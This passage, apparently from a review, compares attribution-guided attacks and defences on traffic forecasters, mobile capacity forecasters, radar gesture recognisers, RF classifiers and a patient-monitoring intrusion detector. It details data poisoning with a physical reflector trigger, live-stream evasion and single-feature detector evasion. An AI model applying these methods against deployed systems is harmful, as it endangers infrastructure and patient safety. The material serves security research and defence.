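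Better evidence for saliency comes from a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023). They repeated each experiment five times, with white-box access and 20% of the sensors altered. On Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area, the average error was 7.82 (standard deviation 0.74) with salient sensors and 6.42 (0.82) with random ones. On PeMS-D4, a second Californian dataset that records vehicle counts, the errors were 106.2 and 84.8 vehicles per five minutes. The gap was smaller for ASTGCN on the same data (120.2 against 111.9), and the saliency attack's results varied between runs by more than this gap.

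Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, objects that an attacker who can alter 20% of a city's sensors is implausible, and that real attackers would rarely want to raise the average error across a city. They would more likely want to make one road look congested, perhaps to divert traffic past a particular place. Such an attack can multiply the error on the targeted roads several times over while barely changing the citywide average, so an operator who watches only the average could miss it.

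Zhang's attacker trains a surrogate model and chooses a few sensors by degree, by saliency on the surrogate, or by following a connected route. Zhang calls saliency "the strongest few-node choice", but it works only if the surrogate ranks the sensors much as the real model would. Choosing by degree requires only a map of the road network. Liu, Zhang and Liu found a large benefit from saliency in the Bay Area with white-box access and 65 sensors, but in the earlier test with a surrogate it barely beat centrality. An attacker with a surrogate and a few sensors may therefore gain much less from saliency.

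### Training forecasters on attacked data

The same attacks can help defenders through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + M \odot \delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

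where the mask $M$ selects the sensors to attack in each round. The developer knows the correct speeds $y$ from past records and doesn't need surrogate labels.

Adversarial training worked well on Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area. In the original tests by Liu and colleagues, an attack on random sensors raised an undefended model's error from 2.03 to 6.15. Training on attacks against random sensors reduced the error under attack to 2.54, and training on attacks against salient sensors reduced it to 2.47. Both defenses slightly raised the error on unaltered data, to 2.12 and 2.09 respectively. Liu and colleagues tested the defended models against random selection and three map-based rules but didn't report results for the saliency attack itself.

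Liu, Zhang and Liu filled that gap. Under a saliency attack on 20% of the sensors, the error was 2.20 for a model trained on random sensors and 2.23 for one trained on salient sensors. The difference was far smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.15), so saliency gave the defender no visible advantage over random selection. The attacker's advantage from saliency also almost disappeared, since the saliency attack and the random attack both produced an error of about 2.2 against the model trained on random sensors.

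Varying the attacked sensors during training mattered more. Models trained on attacks against a fixed set, chosen by degree or PageRank, were less robust than models trained on attacks against a new random set each time. Attacking more sensors during training didn't help. When 80% were attacked, training became unstable and the model overfitted, while attacking 10% gave better results.

Liu, Zhang and Liu then trained a second neural network to select the sensors. It picks them one at a time, and its reward is how much more forecasting loss its selection causes than the saliency selection does. To keep the forecaster from forgetting earlier attacks as the sensors change, they also trained it to stay close to the forecasts its previous version made on unaltered data. Together, these changes reduced the error under the saliency attack to 2.09 and made it vary less between runs.

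On other models, adversarial training gave less protection and reduced accuracy on unaltered data more. For ASTGCN on the vehicle-count data, training on random sensors reduced the error under a saliency attack from 120.2 to 69.6, still about two and a half times the undefended model's error on unaltered data. It also raised the error on unaltered data from 27.3 to 34.7, so an operator would have to accept worse forecasts every day for partial protection against an attack that might never happen.

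Zhang raises a deeper problem, which is that adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of attack that it uses. Zhang's own attack has no limit on the size of a change. Instead, it looks for false readings that resemble a real traffic jam:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \ell\big(f(x+\delta)_i,\, y^{\text{jam}}\big) + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{space}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_3 R_{\text{time}}(x+\delta).$$

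The first term pulls the forecasts for the targeted roads $\mathcal{T}$ towards a low speed $y^{\text{jam}}$. The second discourages altering many readings. $R_{\text{space}}$ penalises readings that differ from those of neighbouring sensors, and $R_{\text{time}}$ penalises abrupt changes in speed. Models trained against attacks with a size limit gained little protection. Training against the jam-like attack helps more, but a model that learns to discount such readings also discounts real congestion.

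Zhang therefore adds a detector that measures how much each sensor's reading differs from those upstream and downstream and how abruptly it changes. The detector gives the forecaster a suspicion score for each sensor as an extra input, so the forecaster can rely more on neighbouring sensors without discarding the suspicious reading. Zhang tested this defence against an attacker with full knowledge of both the detector and the forecaster. The defence beat adversarial training on the same jam-like attack in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its lead was largest on an attack that was not used to train either defence. The detector is based on how traffic moves along roads and uses no attributions.

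### Ranking base stations with DeExp

Mobile operators forecast the traffic at each base station to decide how much capacity to reserve. *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting* (2023) introduced DeExp, a tool that used LRP attributions to find the base stations that most influence a forecast. Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *DEEXP*, extended it with a modified Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the neural network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

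They used traffic records from Milan and another large European city, taken at ten-minute intervals. Both datasets divide the city into squares 325 metres wide, each representing a base station. For each square in a 21 × 21 area, they trained small models that forecast its traffic from the last three readings of the 5 × 5 grid around it. One kind of model predicts the traffic itself, and the other predicts how much capacity to reserve, with training that penalises shortfalls more than surpluses. Across both cities, this came to 1,764 models. For each model, the attacker has to pick one of the 25 stations in the grid to alter.

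An attribution for one forecast consists of 75 scores, one for each station at each of the three time steps. DeExp ranks the stations using only the 25 scores for the latest time step, on the assumption that recent traffic matters most. This is simpler than adding up scores over time, but it would miss a station whose influence comes with a delay.

Ordinary Grad-CAM was designed for classification, so Moghadas Gholian and colleagues adapted it. Their version uses the first convolutional layer, where each position still corresponds closely to a place on the map. It multiplies every activation by its own gradient, without averaging the gradients first:

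$$R_k = A_k \odot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial A_k},$$

where $A_k$ holds the activations of the $k$-th pattern detector and $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. It then runs the layer in reverse to turn the products $R_k$ into scores for the 25 stations. A further rule swaps a station's high and low rankings under certain conditions, so the final order is not purely an attribution.

The attacker in their scenario controls infected phones or other connected devices and uses them to generate extra traffic. The attack can only add traffic, since removing other people's traffic would require jamming their signals. To compare strategies fairly, Moghadas Gholian and colleagues first run a one-step gradient attack that spreads extra traffic over the grid, and measure the total added. Each of the other strategies then adds that total to a single station.

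Attacking the highest-ranked station makes the forecast too high, so the operator reserves capacity that nobody uses. Attacking the lowest-ranked station makes it too low, which is more expensive because customers don't get the service they paid for. The "least relevant" station probably has this effect because the scores are signed, so the lowest score can belong to a station where extra traffic pushes the forecast down. For example, a model might have learned that when a station by a stadium is busy, one in the centre is quiet.

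To check the rankings, they tried the injection at each of the 25 stations and recorded which caused the most overprovisioning. With small injections, that station was nearly always among Grad-CAM's top three. Three random stations would include it 12% of the time. Grad-CAM's accuracy fell as the injections grew, and LRP did slightly better than Grad-CAM at the largest size. Injections at the stations chosen by SHAP and LIME caused no more damage than injections at random stations, whatever their size.

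These results roughly match the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, since the modified Grad-CAM relies on gradients and LRP measures contribution. But SHAP also measures contribution, and failed even with large injections. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues only briefly describe how they applied SHAP, so it's hard to tell whether the method or its set-up caused the failure.

When attackers added up to 10% of average traffic at the stations that Grad-CAM selected, the forecasting error of the worst-affected tenth of models rose by as much as 100%, and with about 20% it rose by 250%. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues write in their introduction that attacking one well-chosen station does more harm than the standard gradient attack. Their results support this for shortfalls, which the gradient attack often reduced. For overprovisioning, the gradient attack and the exhaustive search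 did the most damage.

Simply attacking the busiest station would not have worked as well as the paper's method, because the correlation between a station's traffic and the shortfall it could cause was close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.01 on average). But the paper does not test the most obvious rule, which is to add traffic at the station whose demand the model is forecasting. That rule would not always choose the most damaging station, which in one of the paper's examples was in a corner of the grid, but it might still have beaten random selection by a wide margin.

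Exhaustive search is also more practical than they suggest. They treat it as impossible in practice because an attacker in a live network can't go back and try a different station. But LRP and Grad-CAM both require a copy of the model, and anyone with a copy can simulate 25 injections without touching the network. The simulation would show which injection moves the forecast most, though it wouldn't reveal the true future demand. In a grid this small, attributions save the attacker very little computation.

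### How an operator could use the ranking

Moghadas Gholian and colleagues present DeExp mainly as a tool for operators, who can use its ranking to decide which stations to monitor most closely. Their attacker can't compute the ranking without the forecasting model, and so would hit an influential station only by chance.

They suggest watching for a sudden drop in forecasting accuracy and then replacing the affected station's readings with those from the same hour a week earlier. In their example, which covers about five hours, this brings the forecast close to what it would have been without the attack. But a concert or an emergency also causes a sudden rise in traffic, and using last week's readings would then hide real demand just when the operator needs to see it. They also propose limiting how much traffic a station accepts and moving load to other stations.

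The ranking has limits as a guide for defence. The same station can rank high at one time and low at another, so an operator would have to keep recomputing the scores or protect every station that is often near either end of the ranking. Each station also needs its own model, so an operator with thousands of stations would have to train thousands of models or find a way to group the stations. The datasets are also old, with the Milan records dating from 2013 and 2014 and the others from a 4G network in 2019. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues found no public city-scale data from an operator's 5G network.

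### Attacking a live stream

Forecasting systems receive readings one at a time, which restricts an attacker much more than most experiments do. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, list three constraints. Successive input windows overlap, so a false reading stays in the input for several forecasts. The attacker can't change readings the system has already received. The attacker also doesn't know future traffic, which determines how much damage a change will do.

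The road-sensor attack by Liu and colleagues handles the unknown future with surrogate labels but breaks the other two constraints. It alters all 12 readings of each selected sensor, including those from almost an hour ago. Five minutes later, 11 of those readings are still in the input window, but the attack may assign them different false values or select different sensors. No one could carry out the attack in this form, so its results are best read as an estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

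Because overlapping windows can contain the same reading, Su and colleagues require a single false value for each time step. Their method chooses the perturbation for each reading by combining the gradients from all the windows that contain it. In their tests, this worked better than earlier attacks adapted to the same rule. But some of those windows end well after the reading arrives, so the method needs data that a live attacker wouldn't have yet. It suits someone who can alter a stored series before the model processes it.

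Miermont and colleagues designed a simple attack that respects all three constraints. At each time step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and queries the model with the true current reading, with the reading raised by $\epsilon$ and with it lowered by $\epsilon$. The attacker then makes whichever change gives the worst forecast, judged against the estimate, or no change if neither makes the forecast worse. The attacker can lower the reading by silencing their own devices, if those devices normally transmit all the time. The attack uses neither gradients nor attributions, and an attacker who can't query the real model can use a surrogate.

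They tested it on 25 locations in Milan and on 30 base stations from a 5G dataset that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released in 2024. Each model uses six past readings from one location to forecast the capacity needed at the next time step. They measured damage by the cost to the operator. If $z$ is the forecast minus the real demand, on a scale where 1 is roughly peak traffic, the cost is

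$$c(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0, \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1, \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

Any shortfall carries a penalty of at least 1, while the penalty for a surplus is only about equal to the capacity wasted. The penalty is lowest when the forecast is 0.1 above demand and rises steeply just below that point, so lowering the forecast slightly can do a lot of harm.

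In Milan, an attacker who could predict traffic well raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31 by altering readings by up to 10% of peak traffic. The share of forecasts that fell short of demand rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. Even when the attacker predicted poorly, the attack did more damage than raising or lowering readings at random. An attacker who knew future traffic exactly raised the cost to about 3.1 times its original level, compared with 2.4 times for one who predicted it well. Experiments that give the attacker the true future values therefore overstate the danger, though by less than one might expect.

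Even these figures probably overstate how well the attack would work. Miermont and colleagues simulated a traffic predictor by adding random noise to the true future values. The simulated errors average out to zero, whereas a real predictor might be wrong in the same direction for hours. The attack also had its greatest effect on the next forecast and faded over the following five, as unaltered readings replaced the false ones.

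On the ITU data, the same attack raised the cost only from 0.13 to 0.23, and shortfalls from 2.3% to 4.4%. The models weren't much more stable, since the attack changed their forecasts by 17% on average, compared with 21% in Milan. The difference came mostly from the safety margin, because the ITU forecasts were usually further above demand, so a shift of the same size took them below it less often. An operator could therefore reduce the effect of an attack by reserving a little more capacity, though this would waste some of it.

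Each of these models uses data from only one location, so the attacker chooses a direction but not a station. Extending the attack to DeExp's grid of 25 stations would take 51 queries per time step, one without changes and two for each station. That seems feasible in ten minutes if the operator doesn't limit queries. Attributions would be more useful for choosing 32 of 325 road sensors together, because there are too many combinations to try. None of these studies tests using attributions to choose devices under all three constraints, so the value of this approach against a live system is unknown.

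Operators also retrain their models on recent data, which may include the attacker's false readings. Miermont and colleagues trained new models entirely on attacked data and tested them on clean data. When the changes were 20% of peak traffic, training on random changes raised the cost by 0.25, but training on the carefully chosen changes of a well-informed attacker raised it by only 0.02. They suggest that the chosen changes follow a pattern that a model can learn without losing accuracy on clean data. If so, an attacker who wants the damage to last after retraining might do better with random changes, even though carefully chosen ones do more damage at first.

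## Choosing which radar frames to poison in activity recognition

A backdoor attack starts with the training data, unlike the attacks on road and mobile networks. The attacker can use attributions to choose which time steps of the training examples to poison. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) used SHAP values this way to attack a radar system that recognises hand gestures. Their trigger is a small metal reflector that the attacker carries.

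### How the system recognises a gesture

Millimetre-wave radar sends out radio signals with a wavelength of a few millimetres and picks up the echoes. Software turns the echoes into heatmaps that show how strongly objects reflect at each distance and angle. Bi and colleagues represent each gesture as 32 successive heatmaps, which they call frames. Each frame is one time step that holds a whole image instead of a few readings.

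A convolutional network (CNN) extracts a list of features from each frame. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one time step to the next, then processes the 32 lists in order. A final layer classifies the sequence as one of six gestures: push, pull, left swipe, right swipe, clockwise turn or anticlockwise turn.

Three participants performed each gesture 40 times at each of 12 positions in front of the radar, which gave 8,640 samples. The model correctly classified 1,718 of the 1,728 clean test samples (99.42%).

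### Choosing the frames and the position

In Bi and colleagues' scenario, the operator can't record enough data alone and accepts samples from public datasets and individual users. One contributor is the attacker, who can't access the operator's computers or control the training, but knows the model's architecture and trains a surrogate model on clean data. The attacker wants the operator's model to classify, for example, a push as a pull when the reflector is present. An operator who looks through the contributed data may not notice anything wrong. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can spot a cat labelled as a dog, but a push labelled as a pull is much harder to spot in a heatmap.

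To choose frames, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute a SHAP value for each frame, which measures its contribution to the LSTM's output. Bi and colleagues did this for 6,912 samples, or 80% of the dataset, and counted how often each frame ranked first. If all frames were equally likely to rank first, each would do so in about 3% of samples, but the most frequent one did so in roughly a tenth. Some frames matter more often than others, but the most important frame still varies a lot between recordings.

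The attacker then replaces the top $k$ frames of a clean recording with frames that contain the reflector, and labels the recording as the target gesture. Only the training recordings are partly poisoned. During the attack, the reflector is present in all 32 frames.

SHAP values also help to settle where the reflector goes. A simulator predicts how the heatmaps would change with the reflector in different positions. For each frame $i$, the method looks for a position $p_i$ that changes the CNN's features a lot and the heatmap only a little. The best position differs between frames because the hand moves, but the attacker can't move the reflector from frame to frame. The method therefore picks a single compromise position,

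$$p^* = \arg\min_p \sum_i \phi_i \, \| p_i - p \|,$$

where the weight $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of frame $i$, so that the important frames have more influence on the result. This works as intended only if the weights aren't negative. SHAP values can be, and a negative one would favour positions further from $p_i$. Bi and colleagues don't say how they handle this.

### Chosen frames against the first eight

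Bi and colleagues recorded the training data in a hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom. They trained the model 30 times in each experiment and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate with eight poisoned frames and an injection rate of 0.4. The injection rate measures how much of the training data the attacker poisons.

| Poisoned frames | Reflector position | Attack success rate |
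|---|---|---|
| Chosen with SHAP | Optimised | 84% |
| Chosen with SHAP | Deliberately poor | 66% |
| First eight | Optimised | 57% |
| First eight | Deliberately poor | 48% |

Choosing the frames raised the success rate by 27 percentage points when the position was good and by 18 points when it was poor. Elsewhere in the paper, Bi and colleagues treat a two-point difference as normal fluctuation, so these gains are probably real.

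The attacker may not need SHAP to choose which frames to poison. The first eight frames cover the start of a gesture, when the hand may have barely moved and a push may look much like a swipe. An LSTM can also retain little information about early inputs by the end of the sequence. The first eight frames may therefore be close to the worst choice. Poisoning the middle eight, or the eight with the most movement, might have worked as well as the SHAP selection, but Bi and colleagues did not test either rule or random frames.

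The evidence for the position has a similar weakness, since it was compared with only one deliberately poor position. The SHAP-weighted compromise was also not compared with a plain average of the best positions for each frame. Most of the improvement may come from the simulator.

It is also unclear why the attacker should limit the number of poisoned frames. Bi and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 frames and found that attack success rose quickly with the number, but they didn't try all 32. An attacker who recorded the whole gesture with the reflector would get 32 poisoned frames without selecting or splicing any. Poisoning fewer frames changes less of each recording, but splicing could leave sudden jumps between frames that a careful operator might detect.

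The success rate also depended on the pair of gestures. It exceeded 80% when the target was the mirror image of the real gesture, as with push and pull. It was a little over 60% when the attacker wanted a push to be classified as a right swipe, and a little over 70% when the target was an anticlockwise turn. Accuracy on clean samples was about 95% for the push-to-pull attack and about 90% for the left-to-right attack. Bi and colleagues describe these attacks as stealthy, but an operator who expected 99% accuracy might well investigate the drop.

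The room may also explain part of these figures. The poisoned frames seem to come from the same classroom as the attack recordings, while the clean training data come from the hallway. If so, the model could have learned to associate traces of the classroom, as well as the reflector, with the target gesture. The system filters out background reflections, which reduces this risk. Testing gestures performed in the classroom without the reflector would check for it directly, but Bi and colleagues don't say which room their clean test samples come from. This problem affects the success rates more than the differences between rows of the table.

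Two studies of backdoors in radio signals make comparisons that are missing here. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues attacked models that recognise individual transmitters by tiny manufacturing flaws that show up in their signals. Each input has 256 time steps. They used LIME on a surrogate model to score blocks of 32 time steps, and put the trigger in the highest-scoring block. For comparison, they used a cruder trigger that always alters the first eight time steps. Across 12 combinations of model and Wi-Fi dataset, the LIME-guided attack succeeded 97.1% to 100% of the time, and the fixed one 96.2% to 99.9%.

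The guided attack used a smaller trigger than the fixed attack and usually reduced accuracy on clean data less. In one case, accuracy was 71.8% without an attack, 65.2% after the guided attack and 57.7% after the fixed one. But when Zhao and colleagues put random noise in the block that LIME had chosen, accuracy was 60.5%, so most of the guided attack's advantage in accuracy in that case came from designing the trigger's values. They didn't test the small trigger at a fixed position.

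*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) compares an attack that places its trigger using SHAP with an earlier attack that places it at random. Both target a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. In heavy noise, the SHAP attack succeeded 68.7% of the time and the random one 22.7%. When the signal was much stronger than the noise, the figures were 80.3% and 73.6%. A third attack, also designed without explanations, reached 41.4% in heavy noise and 80.5% with a strong signal. The attacks also differed in their trigger values and in what the attacker knew, so SHAP may not explain the gap in heavy noise. Still, the results fit the idea that a good position matters most when the model can barely detect the trigger.

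### How much data the attacker must poison

Bi and colleagues never define the injection rate. In their threat model, they refer to "a small portion of poisoned samples", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.4 if it means 40% of all the training data. Zhao and colleagues define their poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set and set it at 0.1.

The size of the dataset suggests that the 40% poisoning rate is a share of the gesture under attack, not of the whole training set. If the 6,912 samples used for SHAP are also the training set, it contains 1,152 samples of each gesture. Poisoning 40% of the whole set would take 2,765 samples, more than twice the number of pushes it contains. If the rate applies only to pushes, the attacker poisons about 461 of them, or 6.7% of the training set.

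That is still a lot of data for one contributor. Each of the three participants recorded 480 pushes, and the attacker would have to supply nearly as many poisoned ones. In a dataset with hundreds of contributors, poisoning the same share would require far more recordings than a typical contributor provides, so the attacker might need to use many accounts or generate samples artificially. The attack's success rose quickly as the injection rate increased from 0.1 to 0.5, so an attacker with less data would do noticeably worse.

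### Attacking the frames outside the gesture

The SHAP selection assumes that the frames that matter most to a clean model are the best ones to attack. In an earlier radar study, *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) found support for this assumption but also an exception. They attacked trained gesture classifiers without poisoning any data. They used 2,347 recordings of nine people making six gestures, such as swiping, drumming and giving a thumbs up. Each input has 50 frames. They padded shorter recordings with copies of a median frame, computed from the whole dataset so that it doesn't favour any gesture.

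One of their attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length and may alter any frame. It concentrated its changes on certain frames and altered the padding much less. To see whether those frames were important, Ozbulak and colleagues replaced each frame in turn with the median frame and measured how much the correct class's score changed. The frames with the largest effect were also the ones the attack had altered most. Grad-CAM highlighted largely the same frames.

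Some of this agreement follows from how they measured importance. A padding frame is a copy of the median frame, so replacing it with the median frame changes nothing and its importance is exactly zero. SHAP would also give it zero, whatever the model, if the median frame stood in for absent frames. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the contrast between gesture and padding, so it is weaker evidence that the scores can rank the frames within a gesture.

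Ozbulak and colleagues then attacked only the padding frames. At each iteration, their method follows the gradient of the target class but changes only the three padding frames it has altered least so far, which spreads the perturbation evenly. The table compares this with an ordinary attack on all frames, essentially PGD started from the unaltered input. Both attacks assume white-box access. Perturbation size is the median Euclidean length.

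| Model | All frames: success | All frames: size | Padding only: success | Padding only: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 0.79 | 84% | 3.34 |
| Large convolutional network | 100% | 0.19 | 74% | 3.07 |
| CNN-LSTM | 100% | 0.26 | 78% | 4.47 |

Frames that contribute nothing to a prediction can therefore still change it. The failures came mostly from drumming and shaking, which last about three seconds on average and leave little or no padding to alter. The padding attack also worked against models the attacker couldn't access. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but different training data, the attack succeeded 51% to 73% of the time.

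The padding contributes nothing to the original prediction, but the model can still be sensitive to small changes in it. Importance scores seem to be better at showing where a small perturbation is enough for an attack than where an attack is possible. The padding attack needed perturbations with 4 to 17 times the Euclidean length of the ordinary attack's, but spread them so thinly that the largest change to any value was typically between 0.012 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The padding would therefore look like a poor target under a limit on Euclidean length, but a much better one under a limit on the change to each value.

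The system creates the padding itself, so an attacker can alter it only by accessing the data after that step. An operator could block this attack by overwriting the padding with the original median frame just before classification. This wouldn't protect quiet frames recorded before or after the gesture, because those come from the sensor.

The link between importance and vulnerability is even weaker for a backdoor, because the poisoned data change what the model responds to. SHAP values from a clean surrogate show which frames a clean model relies on, but a model repeatedly exposed to the reflector in other frames can learn to rely on those too. Bi and colleagues' attack still succeeded 57% of the time when they poisoned only the first eight frames, so an operator who checked only the highest-ranked frames of the training data could miss a working backdoor.

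### Defences against the reflector

Bi and colleagues propose three defences but test none. The simplest is to add other sensors, such as cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They note that similar physical backdoors can fool these too, though the attacker would then need a trigger that works on several sensors at once. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025), which covers engineered surfaces that control how radio waves reflect, similarly recommends checking whether a radar target looks consistent over time and from different viewpoints, frequencies and sensors. Checks over time could expose the spliced training samples, in which the reflector appears and vanishes between frames, but would be less useful during the attack, when the reflector is present throughout.

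Another proposal is to train a separate model to detect the reflector, both in contributed data and during use. The reflection changes with the person's position and the direction they face, so Bi and colleagues suggest giving the detector both along with the heatmap. The detector would also need to distinguish the reflector from harmless metal objects that people carry, because a home system that rejected every gesture made near such an object would be of little use.

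The operator could instead add training samples that contain reflectors but have the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the reflectors. Bi and colleagues suggest generating such samples artificially and concentrating on the positions an attacker would choose. The operator could find these positions with the same SHAP analysis, without needing a surrogate. The defence depends on guessing the kind of trigger in advance and having enough correctly labelled samples to outweigh the poisoned ones.

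Singha and colleagues tested a defence against a simpler attack that changes the labels of training samples but not the recordings. They used a similar CNN-LSTM and the same six gestures. Their filter first learns which recordings resemble each other without using the labels, then compares each sample's label with those of its 250 nearest neighbours, and trains mainly on the samples whose labels agree. Without the filter, changing 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy to about 70%. With the filter, accuracy stayed above 90% even when 40% of the labels were wrong. The filter didn't reduce accuracy on clean data.

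The samples in the reflector attack also have wrong labels, so the filter might catch them. A poisoned push still has 24 ordinary frames, so its nearest neighbours may be real pushes with the correct label. But if the reflector makes the poisoned samples resemble each other more than they resemble real pushes, a group of 461 could supply all 250 neighbours, which would share the same wrong label. Singha and colleagues also found that the filter made more errors when the attacker always swapped the same gestures than when the changes were random, and a backdoor always uses the same swap.

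General-purpose backdoor defences have had mixed results on radio signals. Salmi and Bogucka tried three detectors on their SHAP-guided attack, and none detected it reliably. One, which looks for clusters in the network's internal activations, detected 8% of it, compared with 72% of the easiest attack to detect.

Zhao and colleagues had more success repairing the model after training. They removed half of its neurons and retrained the rest on clean data at five times the original learning rate. On the raw Wi-Fi signals, this cut the LIME-guided attack's success rate to between 18% and 71%, and the fixed trigger's to between 1% and 51%. The repair required trusted clean data equal to 30% of the training set. An operator who relies on outside contributors because clean recordings are scarce would find it hard to get that much.

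## Altering a single feature in patient monitoring and network intrusion detection

The smallest mask an attacker can use covers a single input. Studies of intrusion detectors have tested how much damage an attacker can do by altering one well-chosen input, mostly on tables in which each row describes a network connection or part of one. Each column, or feature, holds either a reading, such as a heart rate, or a summary, such as the average number of bits sent per second. *Minimal but Lethal* (Siqueira, Lui and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP values to choose one feature to alter in a patient monitoring system.

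### The patient-monitoring attack

The data come from a test system at Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL). Sensors on a patient's body send readings to a gateway, which passes them over a network to a server, and the attacker's laptop intercepts them on the way. The dataset, WUSTL-EHMS-2020, has 16,318 records, each with 35 features of the network traffic and eight measurements of the patient, such as temperature and blood oxygen. About 12.5% of the records come from two kinds of attack. In data alteration, the laptop changes packets before they reach the server, while in the attack labelled spoofing it only reads them.

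Siqueira and colleagues dropped four features and trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to classify each record as benign, data alteration or spoofing. On the 20% of records held out for testing, it caught 194 of 196 data alterations and 174 of 240 spoofing records.

Their attacker gets the model and its training data from an insider, such as a system administrator. The attacker computes SHAP values for the attack records that the detector missed, averages the absolute values for each feature and shortlists the top three. The idea is that whatever made these attacks look harmless could disguise others too. For data alteration, though, the ranking is based on only the two records that the detector missed.

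The attack itself is much simpler than PGD. It shifts the chosen feature $j$ by the same amount in every attack record:

$$x'_j = x_j + \delta\,\sigma_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $\delta$ here is a single number between 0 and 1.

The table shows how the shift affected the detector's F1 score for each kind of attack. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is zero if it catches none. Source load is the rate at which the sender transmits data, and source jitter is how much the timing of the sender's packets varies. Inter-packet time is the gap between packets from the receiver. The features are in the order Siqueira and colleagues list them from the SHAP analysis.

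| Attack | Altered feature | No shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alteration | Source load | 99% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Data alteration | Inter-packet time | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Data alteration | Source jitter | 99% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Spoofing | Source port | 81% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| Spoofing | Body temperature | 81% | 81% | 58% | 49% | 37% |
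| Spoofing | Source jitter | 81% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A high SHAP rank did not guarantee that a feature was a good target. For data alteration, shifting the second-ranked feature achieved nothing. The third-ranked feature was the best target for the smallest shift, and source load was better only for larger shifts. SHAP measures a feature's contribution to the prediction rather than the prediction's sensitivity to that feature, so its ranking can easily differ from the order of the best targets.

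The features may have behaved so differently because source loads vary much less than inter-packet times in plots of the data-alteration records. Source loads lie between about 2.35 and 2.65 standard deviations below average. A shift of a third of a standard deviation, which was enough for every record to evade detection, moves nearly all of them out of that range. Inter-packet times range from about 2 to 12 standard deviations above average, so a shift of one standard deviation makes little difference.

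The shift may also have gone the wrong way. High inter-packet times and low source loads both make the detector more likely to flag a record as an attack. Siqueira and colleagues don't give the direction of the shift, but it was presumably upward for source load. If it was also upward for inter-packet time, it made the records look more like attacks. The ranking uses absolute values, which omit the direction of each feature's effect, so an attacker would need the signed scores to choose which way to shift a feature.

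The spoofing results raise doubts about the detector. Reading packets can't change a patient's temperature, yet temperature ranked second. Perhaps the patient's temperature was in a particular range during the recorded attacks, and the detector learned the coincidence. The source port, a number that identifies the sender's end of a connection, may have the same problem. Shifting it by a tenth of a standard deviation cut F1 from 81% to 29%, so the detector may have memorised which ports were in use at the time. An eavesdropper who changed the temperature readings to avoid detection would have to tamper with the data, which is a different and riskier attack.

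### Missing controls and HopSkipJump

Siqueira and colleagues did not test randomly chosen features, so their results can't show how much SHAP helped. An attacker with the model could also try all 39 remaining features, since each trial only requires shifting one column and rerunning the detector. SHAP reduced the number of features to try from 39 to three, which saves very little work.

They did compare their attack with HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright designed for attackers who see only the predicted class (*HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019). HopSkipJump starts from a heavily altered input that already fools the model and moves it back towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the prediction changes. It then tries small random changes around that point, checks which ones fool the model, and uses the results to estimate the direction that leads most directly across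 the boundary. It steps in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Repeating this gradually shrinks the perturbation.

HopSkipJump made every data-alteration and spoofing record look benign. The single-feature attack matched it on data alteration but not on spoofing, where Siqueira and colleagues report 93% evasion. That figure is consistent with the F1 score of 12%, but in their detailed counts for this attack, 205 of 240 records (85%) passed as benign. The detector had already missed 66 of these before the attack.

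Siqueira and colleagues consider the single-feature attack stealthier because HopSkipJump changed all the features. But HopSkipJump's average changes were typically only about a thousandth to a hundredth of a standard deviation per feature, whereas the single-feature attack shifted source load by a third of a standard deviation and the source port by about nine-tenths. HopSkipJump therefore does better when the size of each change is limited, but worse when the number of changes is limited. Its small changes also aren't necessarily feasible, because they include fractional changes to the numbers that stand for network addresses, and a packet can't come from a fraction of an address.

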